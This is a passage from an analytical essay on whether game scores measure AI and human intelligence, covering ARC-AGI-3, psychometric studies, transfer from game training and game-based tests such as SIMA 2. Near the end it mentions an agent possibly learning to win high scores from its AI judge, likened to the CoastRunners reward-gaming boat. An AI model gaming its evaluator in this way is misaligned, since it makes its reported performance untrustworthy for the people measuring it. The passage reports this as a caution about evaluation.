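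ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats all companies alike and that a future AGI ought to manage under those conditions. The equal treatment makes it the better tool for comparing models. But the human participants could remember what they were thinking from one move to the next, although they had no scratch paper. A player who forgot everything except a short note after each move would be struggling with the forgetting as well as the puzzle. In Messick's terms, the standard harness adds an irrelevant difficulty, so the adapter score is the better guide to whether Astra can learn a new game of this kind. The adapter score's drawback is that outsiders cannot read the reasoning that OpenAI's software preserves.

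At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Because the baseline is a median, a typical successful player would beat it on about half the levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games, but it found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

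Astra's notes show how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record the positions of objects, the lengths of moving parts, the effect of clicking each cell, and its planned moves in order. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize credits that result to the model and its tools together, since the human players had no such help.

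Whatever went on inside Astra, its notes record the parts of a game, how they interact and what will follow. Critics had said a high score would not require this kind of model. The spring models, which instead matched new pictures to old ones, failed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models, took Astra's notes as vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the system impressive but thinks the key question is how robust its ability is. He expects plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and does not accept the score as proof of AGI.

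The efficiency applies only to moves. The adapter run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while a human participant cost roughly $13 per attempt. Prices for AI tend to fall quickly, so the difference is weak evidence about intelligence, but it shows how much computation an AI can use to produce a short list of actions.

### Results since September

Astra did not stay alone for long. Models from Google and Anthropic also passed 97% in October and November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. In an account of the foundation's December announcement, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard scores as well:

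| Model | Standard harness | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. The ranking depends on the harness, since Fable 5.2 leads on one measure and GPT-6.2 Astra on the other.

Other models have not caught up, even those that are good at the older ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples without any interaction. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 78% on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest set of those puzzles, and under 6% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 82% and under 3% on the same two tests. The ability to infer a rule from prepared examples does not seem to be enough for a game in which the player must produce the examples by acting.

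The foundation's competition tests cheaper systems, since entries must run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize reported that the leading entry in June, from the company Tufa Labs, used a small open model that played by writing and running code. Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics processor and nine hours of running time.

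Frieder's system runs an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the hardware. Each agent tests its ideas about a game with short bursts of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, which remain available when its working memory fills up. The model's weights do not change during a game, so all the learning happens in these files and in working memory. Frieder attributes the score to many small improvements rather than one idea. Because the system was built for this contest, its score is weaker evidence of general ability than the score of a model that nobody prepared for the contest. But it does show that playing these games well no longer requires the most expensive models.

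### How unfamiliar were the games?

Famous games cannot fairly test how well AI plays unseen games, because any large language model has probably read about them. Solutions to Zork, a text adventure from 1977, have been online for decades, yet ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini earned on average less than a tenth of the available points in a study from early 2026. Guides to Atari games are also widely available, but vision-language models still lost to specialist programs on most of AtariBench. Reading about a game evidently does not make a model able to play it, particularly under time pressure.

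ARC-AGI-3 would be more vulnerable to a leak, because working out the rules is most of the task. Someone who had read a solution could finish in a fraction of the moves. ARC-AGI-3 therefore includes private games, which are probably the best protection available, but testing a commercial model means sending the semi-private games to its maker's servers.

A subtler problem is training on similar games, because Chollet's complaint about bought skill applies to a whole genre as well as to a single game. The foundation believes that this happened with its earlier puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. As evidence, the foundation points to Google's Gemini 3, which referred to the colours of a puzzle correctly although the prompt contained only numbers and no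 key to the colours, so the format must have been in its training data.

The format of ARC-AGI-3 has been public since a preview in July 2025, so every model released in the second half of 2026 could have trained on imitations of its games. Guanghan Ning looked for signs of this with Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored far higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on ARC-AGI-3, but its gain on Witness was much smaller, and it tied with two other models there. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games.

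Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that one bad game could be an accident, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by far less. The evidence therefore suggests both a real improvement in reasoning and an extra gain on the kind of puzzle developers were watching most closely.

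Nobody outside the companies knows what Astra trained on. Three companies passed 97% within about ten weeks, which is equally consistent with a general advance in reasoning and with all three training on the same genre. Astra also finished Portal that month. Portal has no coloured grid, but it came out in 2007, so Astra's training data may have included many walkthroughs of it.

Even if the companies did train on imitations, a model cannot win the private games by recalling an answer, because their rules are different. It would have had to learn how to explore an unfamiliar game, form a theory and test it. Under Chollet's definition, that is close to the ability the test was designed to measure, though a model might have it only for small grid puzzles. To find out, researchers would have to test the same models on unfamiliar games that look nothing like ARC-AGI-3, and Witness covers only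 a similar genre.

### What ARC Prize does not claim

ARC Prize's paper defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human efficiency on private games at first sight. Astra met this standard with the adapter. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, consistent with its position from the start. It describes the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says the test has a "tightly bounded scope and format" and lacks the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

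One reason it gives is that the games are deterministic. A key that turns a bucket once will turn it every time, so a single trial can establish a rule. An animal learning which berries are safe has to cope with exceptions, chance and changes of season. Many of the games also let the player undo a move, which is rarely possible in real life.

ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, along with exploring, modelling and planning, but it also points out that the goals are closed-ended. A designer chose each level's single win condition in advance. Astra was very good at discovering these conditions, but it never had to decide which goals were worth pursuing.

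## Do game results predict ability at anything else?

ARC Prize's caution about its own test leaves open whether a high game score predicts what the player can do outside games. Researchers can test this predictive validity without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. They give the same players a game and another task and see whether the results correlate. Psychologists have done this with people since the 1980s, and the results have favored games more than most of their critics would expect.

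### Games and intelligence tests

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. Psychologists use the term general factor, or *g*, for whatever the tests share. They measure how closely game scores track *g* with correlations, which run from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other.

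Quiroga, Escorial and colleagues (2015), in *Can we reliably measure the general factor of intelligence (g)*, had 188 university students play twelve commercial games in a laboratory and take eleven intelligence tests. A general factor estimated from the games correlated at 0.93 with one estimated from the tests.

Those were "brain games", which already resemble test questions. In *Intelligence and video games* (2019), Quiroga, Diaz and colleagues therefore tested 134 students on ten games of other kinds, including Space Invaders, the paint-shooting game Splatoon and a pool game, played on an iPad and a Wii U console. Few of the students had come across the games before. The two factors had a correlation of 0.79, so they shared about 62% of their variation, compared with 86% in 2015. The researchers suggest the figure was lower because the games may have been less complex and because their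 tests left out knowledge and memory.

In the 2019 study, touchscreen games and games with a controller were related to the tests about equally strongly. Two games that seemed to need little beyond quick reactions were unrelated to tests of mental speed but moderately related to abstract reasoning. Charles Spearman, who proposed *g* in 1904, used the term "indifference of the indicator" for the idea that a problem's surface features hardly matter as long as the problem makes people think. Crude controls therefore don't prevent a game from measuring intelligence in people.

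The 0.79 needs some care, though. It relates two estimated factors, with the noise and peculiarities of each game removed. Single games correlated with the abstract reasoning test at between 0.19 and 0.60. The gain from combining games is easy to calculate. If each of k games correlates with *g* at r, and the games have nothing else in common, their average correlates with *g* at:

R = kr / √(k + k(k − 1)r²)

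If each game's score correlates 0.5 with general intelligence and the games have nothing else in common, the combined score from three games correlates 0.71 with it, and from ten games 0.88. So the human evidence supports using a varied set of games as a test much more than using any single game.

The researchers also chose their games from more than thirty candidates, looking for moderate complexity, screens that kept changing, and little chance to reuse a trick from one level on the next. They left out games that mainly tested dexterity. Their result therefore applies to games chosen as likely tests of intelligence.

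Kokkinakis, Cowling and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between video game expertise and fluid intelligence*, studied League of Legends, an online team battle game much like Dota 2 that had not been chosen for its ability to measure intelligence. Among 56 experienced players, rank in the game correlated at 0.44 with scores on a visual pattern-completion test of fluid intelligence. Rank and test scores therefore shared about 19% of their variation, but with so few players the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.60. Rank was unrelated to skill at reading emotions from people's eyes, so social sensitivity doesn't explain the link. In a second study, performance in the two team battle games peaked among players aged 22 to 27, roughly when fluid intelligence peaks. In two shooting games the youngest players did at least as well. The age pattern in the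 team battle games suggests a link with fluid intelligence, but many other things change between 15 and 30.

Evidence linking game scores to ordinary life is thinner than evidence linking them to intelligence tests, but some exists. Quiroga and colleagues describe Space Matrix, a 2008 game in which players shot spaceships while remembering where they had appeared. Its scores correlated at 0.32 to 0.35 with school grades in English and mathematics.

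### Practice raises the score but not the ability

Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet (2018) pooled the published research in *Video Game Training Does Not Enhance Cognitive Ability* and reached a much less favourable result. The average of 310 correlations between game skill and mental ability was 0.07. The average was 0.03 when researchers measured skill by how often people played, and 0.16 when they used game scores.

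Much of the gap between 0.07 and 0.79 comes from what the researchers correlated. Sala and colleagues averaged results that mostly paired one game measure with one test, so each result included all the noise that the factor method removes. They also included all kinds of games, and tests of attention and memory as well as reasoning. But even the weakest game in the 2019 study correlated more strongly with abstract reasoning than their average of 0.14 for game scores and reasoning tests. The most likely explanation is that carefully chosen games, played under supervision, measure intelligence fairly well, and that a score from an arbitrary game is a poor measure of it.

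They mainly asked whether playing makes people cleverer. They combined 359 comparisons between people who had trained on a video game and people who had not. The trained groups gained 0.07 of a standard deviation more, which is about one point on an IQ scale. Most of that difference disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, which gave estimates between −0.11 and 0.06. *Cognitive training does not enhance general cognition* (2018), a later review of several kinds of training, also found minimal effects on general ability. According to EMJ's *Video Games Linked to Better Cognitive Ability*, a 2026 meta-analysis did find a small, reliable link between playing and ability, but much of its evidence was correlational, so clever people may simply be more likely to play.

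A game can measure an ability without improving it. Tall people do better at basketball, but playing it doesn't make anyone taller. The training results still matter for testing, because they mean that after a thousand hours of practice at one game, a person has a much better score but about the same general ability.

Practice is less of a problem when everyone gets the same amount. In 1989 Patrick Rabbitt and colleagues had people play several sessions of Space Fortress, an arcade game that psychologists designed. The correlation between their game scores and their intelligence test scores rose from 0.28 to 0.68. With equal practice, the game score increasingly reflected who learned fastest, which is close to what Chollet thinks a test should measure.

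### Why the human evidence doesn't carry over

The correlation between game scores and other abilities depends on who takes the test. People have similar brains, senses and experience, so whatever makes one person quicker than another at an unfamiliar puzzle game probably helps with school mathematics too. A person's game score can therefore indicate broader ability, but a machine can reach the same score using a method that is useless for anything else.

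Kokkinakis and colleagues cite research in which intelligence accounts for up to 30% of the variation in chess players' skill. A free chess program on a phone beats every grandmaster, but its wins are not evidence that it has other abilities.

Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance. A test has it across two groups if people with the same ability can expect the same score whichever group they are in. Researchers found that it held between experienced and inexperienced players on a test built in Portal 2. It can't hold between a person who has played Breakout for two hours and a DQN network that has played for 38 days, because the same score means something different for each.

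The argument is weaker within a family of similar machines. Today's leading language models are mostly the same type of network, trained on overlapping text, and they resemble one another far more than Deep Blue resembled Kasparov. A correlation between game results and other abilities across many language models could help predict the abilities of the next one. But we would have to measure that correlation in models, because the human figures can't supply it.

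### From some games to other games

Within Atari, scores on a few games predict scores on the rest. In *Atari-5* (2022), Matthew Aitchison, Penny Sweetser and Marcus Hutter looked for a small set of games that could stand in for all 57, and chose Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. They could estimate an algorithm's median score over all 57 to within about 10% from its scores on those five. Ten games captured 80% of the variation in log-scaled scores across the full set.

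This saves a lot of computing. It also means that the 57 games amount to far fewer than 57 separate tests, because many of them rank algorithms in much the same order. This could be because learning algorithms have something like *g*, or because Atari games all require much the same abilities. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because every score comes from Atari.

Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo applied a tool from educational testing in *Dual Indicators to Analyze AI Benchmarks* (2020). Item response theory treats each game as a question in an exam. In a standard version, the chance that a system succeeds is:

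P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

Here θ (theta) is the system's ability, b is the game's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of winning. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 88% in a game with a discrimination of 2 but only 55% in a game with a discrimination of 0.2. The second game is nearly useless as a test, however hard it is. The analysis can also reveal games with negative discrimination, which weaker systems are more likely to win.

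Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo added a measure of generality, which is high when a system succeeds at the easy games and fails at the hard ones, and low when its successes are scattered. Two programs with the same average can differ a lot in generality. They applied these measures to the Atari collection and to the general video game competition that grew out of the 2013 proposal. The method is good for finding uninformative games and players with uneven results. However, it measures how difficult games are only for the systems in the sample, and it estimates only the ability to win games like those in the set.

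### From games to other benchmarks

Hu and colleagues compared how eight models ranked on a benchmark of six games with how they ranked on 20 established tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming, vision and language. The games were Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), Tetris, the number puzzle 2048, Candy Crush, Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom drama Ace Attorney.

Without the harness, 40% of the game runs did no better than random play, and scores that low can't predict anything. With it, 87% of runs beat random play, and the game rankings correlated with other abilities in plausible ways. Sokoban correlated with mathematics and programming, Tetris and 2048 with tests of spotting patterns, and Ace Attorney with language. Super Mario Bros. results were too erratic to include.

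Ace Attorney also shows how such a correlation can arise for the wrong reason. At first, the models whose answers most resembled fan transcripts of the game did best. After the researchers disguised the names, reworded the text and made the models reason, that link disappeared, and the rankings followed the quality of the reasoning instead.

Next they tried to predict each model's rank on a game as a weighted sum of its ranks in five areas (language, physics, vision, mathematics and programming) plus a constant. The predicted ranks correlated with the real ones at 0.93 for Sokoban, between 0.82 and 0.87 for Candy Crush, Ace Attorney and Tetris, and at 0.30 or less for Super Mario Bros. and 2048.

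The high figures are weak evidence because the formula has six adjustable numbers and was fitted to only eight models. If the ranks were pure noise, an unconstrained fit of this kind would still reach about 0.83 on average. None of the published weights is negative, which suggests that the researchers ruled negative weights out. That would lower the chance figure, but eight models are still too few to establish much. The simpler correlations have a similar problem. Comparing five games with 20 benchmarks gives 100 pairs, and about five of those would pass the usual test of significance by luck.

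### What training on games improves

An experiment gives better evidence than a correlation. If training a model on one task also improves another, the two must draw on something in common. Hu and colleagues took a language model with seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained it by reinforcement learning on small versions of Sokoban or Tetris. These are some of its scores before and after:

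| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, small board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Stacking blocks, shown as a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Stacking blocks, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Shopping on a simulated website | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School mathematics problems | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Writing database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

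Training on either game helped with the other and with planning on a grid. It did not help with mathematics, where the model had little room to improve, and it made the model's database queries worse. The model got better at blocks puzzles that looked like a game board but not at the same kind of puzzle written in words, so much of what it had learned was probably how to handle grids. The shopping result is harder to explain that way, since a website is not a grid.

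Hu and colleagues later asked whether the model had merely learned a format. Telling the untrained model to write out its thoughts before answering changed its scores considerably. But on the grid version of the blocks problem, the trained models beat the untrained one with either format, so format did not explain all of the improvement there.

Other groups have found transfer to mathematics. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play three simple games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game, and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. The training included no mathematics problems, and the only reward was for winning or losing each game. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, compared with 39.7% when it learned by imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model. On one American mathematics competition,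 the self-play model's score rose from 42.4% to 61.6%.

Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, accounted for most of the gain on its own, with an average of 43.4%. Liu and colleagues think the games taught habits that help in mathematics, such as going through cases one by one and working out expected values, and they found examples of these in the model's reasoning. Based on their numbers, I think the gain came from these habits and the model already had the mathematical knowledge, since a three-card game seems unlikely to teach competition mathematics.

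The gains fit this, since they were largest in "base" models, which had not yet been trained to answer questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had that training, gained only 2 points. In some runs without a stabilising step, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 rounds of training, and the transfer also disappeared. Hu and colleagues also noted that some of the starting scores in *SPIRAL* were well below the official figures for the same model, which would make an improvement look larger.

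Results from 2026 also suggest that training on games and puzzles can improve other abilities. *MARSHAL* (Yuan et al., 2026) trained a model on strategic games and then used it in teams of models, where it gained up to 10.0% on a mathematics competition and 3.5% on average. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model improved on hard mathematics problems after practising only logic puzzles following its initial training. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that rewarding wins alone can't separate reasoning that transfers from tricks that work in one game, so it adds a reward for more abstract reasoning. How far such training transfers is still "actively debated", according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026).

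In people, game scores correlate with general ability, but training on games hardly improves it. In language models, training on games does seem to improve other abilities, at least in small models with little other training, but there is only limited evidence that game scores predict those abilities.

### A puzzle champion as a freelancer

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients have paid for. In one project, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut, along with photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good as the professional's.

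GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published in November, reports that Astra scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. So a model can learn unfamiliar puzzle games as efficiently as people and still fail at about four out of five freelance jobs, which means that mastering such games is not enough for most remote work.

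One model can't show whether the two scores tend to go together, and adding a second doesn't settle it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, about twice Astra's score. On ARC-AGI-3, it beat Astra with the standard harness but came slightly behind when each model had its best one, so whether the games predicted which model did better at freelance work depends on the harness. Comparing more models would bring a different problem, because scores on almost every test rose during 2026, so nearly any two tests would correlate across models released at different times.

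Astra's score of 21% also does not show that it lacks general intelligence. Most intelligent adults have never used 3D modelling software and would fail the ring project. The index compares an agent with a specialist in each trade, whereas ARC-AGI-3 compares it with members of the public on tasks nobody has done before. Astra's score was also a large advance on the 2.5% that the best agent scored when the index came out in October 2025.

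Results are similar on work closer to what the models know. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The models tended to stick with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Critics could have predicted this, since research has no win condition to show which finding matters. But the two models also roughly tie on Epoch's index of conventional benchmarks, so those tests miss the difference too.

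### Skills and methods

Google DeepMind makes a different kind of claim for games. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) traces the company's work from its Atari programs through AlphaGo to AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. The AlphaFold work earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. If the game programs did lead to AlphaFold, success at games produced something important outside them.

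Game research probably helped AlphaFold by providing experience with large neural networks, along with the people and money that the game results had attracted. The skill itself did not transfer, since AlphaGo can't fold proteins and AlphaFold was not built from a network that had learned a game. Moufarek and Bolton credit "the spirit of exploration that succeeded in games" but name no particular technique that AlphaFold took from that work. AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that biologists had determined in the laboratory, without an opponent or a score to improve by trial and error.

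AlphaTensor, from 2022, is a clearer case of a method that transferred. DeepMind's researchers turned the search for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers into a single-player game and trained a version of AlphaZero, their program for chess, shogi and Go, to play it. For four-by-four grids, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a procedure with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for the best procedure known since 1969. The method was much the same as in chess, but the network had to learn the new game from scratch.

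Success at games can therefore be evidence about a learning method even when it is not evidence about the trained player. The Atari-5 result, for example, predicts how well an algorithm will do when it is trained from scratch on another game. DeepMind's history is weaker evidence, because a company's account of its successes leaves out the game-playing methods that led to no further successes. The distinction between method and player matters less for a general model, because the same network plays the puzzle game and designs the ring.

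## Can games be designed to meet the objections?

Most of the objections concern the games researchers happened to choose. A game doesn't need to have few controls, fixed rules, a score or an ending, and since 2019 researchers have built or proposed tests that remove these features, usually one or two at a time. Removing a feature is often easy, but it can make performance hard to score.

### Goals that nobody can write as a score

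Many Atari games reveal their goal even to a player who can't see the score, because a bad move ends the game. Agents trained only to seek out new experiences have therefore scored well without being told about points. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, wanted a game without such hints, and chose Minecraft because people pursue so many different goals in it. Their competition set four tasks:

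- find a cave
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build a pen beside a village house and put a pair of farm animals in it
- build a new house in the style of the village, without damaging the village

Entrants received a short English description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward signal. Human judges did the scoring, because a program can easily check whether a player is holding a diamond but not whether a picture is scenic. The organisers recorded each agent in Minecraft worlds held back for the test. Each judge read the task description, watched two agents attempt the task in the same world, and chose the better one or called a draw. TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, turned thousands of these choices into ratings.

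The organisers then had to combine the ratings for the four tasks. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, give the formula:

z = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is an agent's rating on one task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the entrants' ratings on it. Without the minimum of 1, a task that everyone failed could have decided the contest. If the ratings for house-building had a standard deviation of 0.1, an accidental lead of 0.1 would count as much as a lead of one standard deviation at finding caves. This was a real risk in 2021, when all the entrants were about equally bad at building houses.

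The organisers of the 2022 contest added two expert players and an agent that acted at random. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these average scores:

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert players | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, second | 0.13 |
| The organisers' baseline, which imitated the recordings | −0.32 |
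| Random actions | −1.35 |

GoUp used trained networks to find things such as caves, animals and flat ground, and scripts for much of the rest. Its agent built a house by running fixed sequences of moves for pillars, walls and doors. Removing the score therefore didn't rule out narrow solutions, because entrants knew the four tasks months in advance and could still build in skill at them, which Chollet distinguishes from intelligence. The KAIROS team won in 2021 with a similar mixture of learning and scripts. In 2022 it tried to learn the tasks from human preferences, as the organisers had hoped someone would. It won a research prize but finished ninth of the eleven teams listed, just below the baseline.

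The judges did notice things a simple check would miss. In *BEDD*, an analysis of the same judgments, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) found that GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as reliably as people did, but chose poor locations and took poor pictures. A test that recorded only whether there was a waterfall would have rated the agent close to human level.

This kind of judging is slow and imprecise. In 2022 the judges spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, more than five minutes on each, and the organisers discarded another 417 answers as low quality. The judges called a draw in 28 to 44% of comparisons, depending on the task, down from 80% in 2021. The top three teams in 2021 averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. The uncertainty in a single agent's rating on a single task was about 0.7. Averaging over four tasks would roughly halve that, but it would still be much larger than the gaps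 between the three teams. Shah and colleagues say that repeating the judging could plausibly have changed the order of the teams.

The contest's agents are also outdated. General models have since finished Minecraft, so the large gap between people and machines in 2022 is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The method of judging has lasted better.

### Rules that change without warning

Samothrakis and colleagues object to fixed rules. They want games with what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which a player has no basis for putting odds on what comes next. By their definition, the rules, the rewards, and even the available actions and observations can change abruptly at any point, as in their example of a rook that suddenly moves like a bishop. This differs from not yet knowing what an action does, which a player will learn with practice, and from the uncertainty of dice or shuffled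 cards, where practice at least teaches the odds.

One proposed test has two stages. An agent that has learned ordinary chess would first play variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the starting position. It would then play entirely different games, such as poker and backgammon. For each new variant or game, it would get perhaps five to ten demonstration games and no simulator for searching ahead.

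This proposal directly addresses the critics' unstated premise that games are easy to practise. However, Samothrakis and colleagues report no results from game-playing agents, and I see two difficulties. Once a tester lists possible rule changes, developers can train on similar lists, and a change becomes more like a random draw from familiar possibilities than a surprise. The tester's best defence is to keep the changes private, as ARC-AGI-3 does with its games. The second difficulty is deciding what counts as a good score. A strong chess player who watched five games of poker without hearing the rules would probably play badly, so the test would need human baselines before anyone could attribute a machine's failure to a lack of intelligence.

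Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* makes a milder proposal, the Gardner test, named after Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games for the magazine. The AI would learn the rules of a strategy game only when the game began, in ordinary English rather than the formal language of the Stanford competition. It would have to play well, and breaking any rule would mean failing.

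Gardner's variations on tic-tac-toe show how the test could detect a player who recognises the board but ignores a new rule. In the reverse game, the first player to get three in a row loses. A player who blocks an opponent's two in a row out of habit is making a sensible move for the ordinary game, but here it helps the opponent, who might otherwise have had to complete the line.

Move legality is about as objective a measure as a tester can use. But the player knows both the goal and the rules, so the Gardner test solves only the problem of practice, and a harness that rejects illegal moves would make half of the test trivial. Gardner's own games are also a poor choice for language models, whose training data probably includes the solutions. The plain-language games of *Measuring General Intelligence* already come close to what Scientific American proposes.

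### Tests that psychologists designed for animals

Matthew Crosby and colleagues took a different approach in 2019 with the Animal-AI environment, a simulated arena for tests from research on animal minds. The agent is a ball that rolls around looking for food, shown as green and yellow spheres. It sees the arena from its own position, so it has to move to see behind a wall. In one classic test, the food sits inside a transparent cylinder, and the animal has to go round to the open end instead of pushing straight at the food. In others, the food disappears behind a screen, and the tester checks whether the animal still looks for it there.

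Entrants to the first competition could train in the arena with all its objects, but the organisers kept the 900 tests secret. The best entries passed fewer than half of them. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later gave a selection of the tests to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared their results with those of 30 of the AI entries. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children did much better on tasks that required taking a detour, working out where food must be by elimination, or remembering food that had gone out of sight. Both groups did badly at using tools.

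This approach is useful because it pairs each test with a simpler one. If an agent finds food in the open but not behind a screen, the tester learns which ability is missing, which an average score over Atari games can't show. The result on tools is a warning, though. Children of that age use tools every day, so they may have struggled with pushing things around with a ball, which would be irrelevant difficulty in Messick's sense.

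Animal-AI only partly meets the critics' objection that game-playing agents lack bodies. Its agent is a ball that can roll forwards or backwards and turn left or right, which gives it nine possible actions, half as many as the Atari joystick allows. The ball has no limbs, sense of touch or hunger, and its food is a numerical reward. The environment does add perception that depends on movement, and data on how animals and children behave in similar situations.

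In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues, including Voudouris, tested general language models in the arena. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do some of the tests without extra training, but children did better. In 2025 Voudouris and colleagues released a new version with buttons and food dispensers, so testers can see whether an agent learns that pressing a button makes food appear.

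### Any game, through a keyboard and mouse

A developer who builds a special interface for each game does part of the player's work. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that plays without one. It sees the same picture as a human player, with no coordinates or other internal data, and can use 96 keyboard keys, mouse clicks and mouse movements. It can follow typed instructions, sketches and emoji, as well as indirect requests, such as going to the house "colored like a ripe tomato".

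The team made SIMA 2 by training a small version of Google's Gemini model, first on recordings of people playing and then with reinforcement learning. It tested SIMA 2 on two games that it had left out of the training. One was ASKA, a 2024 game about building a Viking village. The other was Minecraft, in which the team set 50 kinds of task. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 at least some of the time, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed two. In both games, SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's.

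For comparison, the team recruited people who had played video games but not these two. On their first attempts at a sample of the tasks, after reading instructions on the controls, they succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The team concludes that SIMA 2's first attempts are approaching those of a human newcomer, but warns against reading much into the comparison. People tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly. Gemini had also presumably been trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft before SIMA 2 played it, and the human newcomers had not read nearly as much about the game, so ASKA is the better test.

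Ordinary Gemini models did very badly with the same controls. On SIMA 2's training games, the small version succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Pro version 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. Using a keyboard and mouse therefore seems to have been a separate skill in 2025, which models did not pick up from text and pictures. Learning it also lowered SIMA 2's scores, by 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on hard science questions, compared with the model it came from. The team calls such losses modest, but they matter in an agent promoted for its generality.

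SIMA 2 meets the objection about controls and much of the one about clean input, though the user still states the goal. Commercial games rarely report whether the agent has done what the user asked, so the team used software to read on-screen messages. To exclude lucky successes, the software often required the message to stay on the screen for several seconds or the agent to stop acting once it had finished. When software could not determine success, five people rated each recording.

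In a further experiment, one copy of Gemini invented tasks in ASKA, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another copy of Gemini scored the recordings from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 trained on its own scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, it succeeded at less than a quarter at first. By the end it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of experienced human players.

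The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same judge trained the agent and measured its improvement. The agent may have learned how to get high scores from the judge as well as how to play, much as the boat in CoastRunners learned to raise its score. But another check didn't depend on the judge. After longer training on tasks that Gemini chose, SIMA 2 got much further through the game's sequence of inventions when following human instructions, and built a shelter within an hour.

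### A world without an ending

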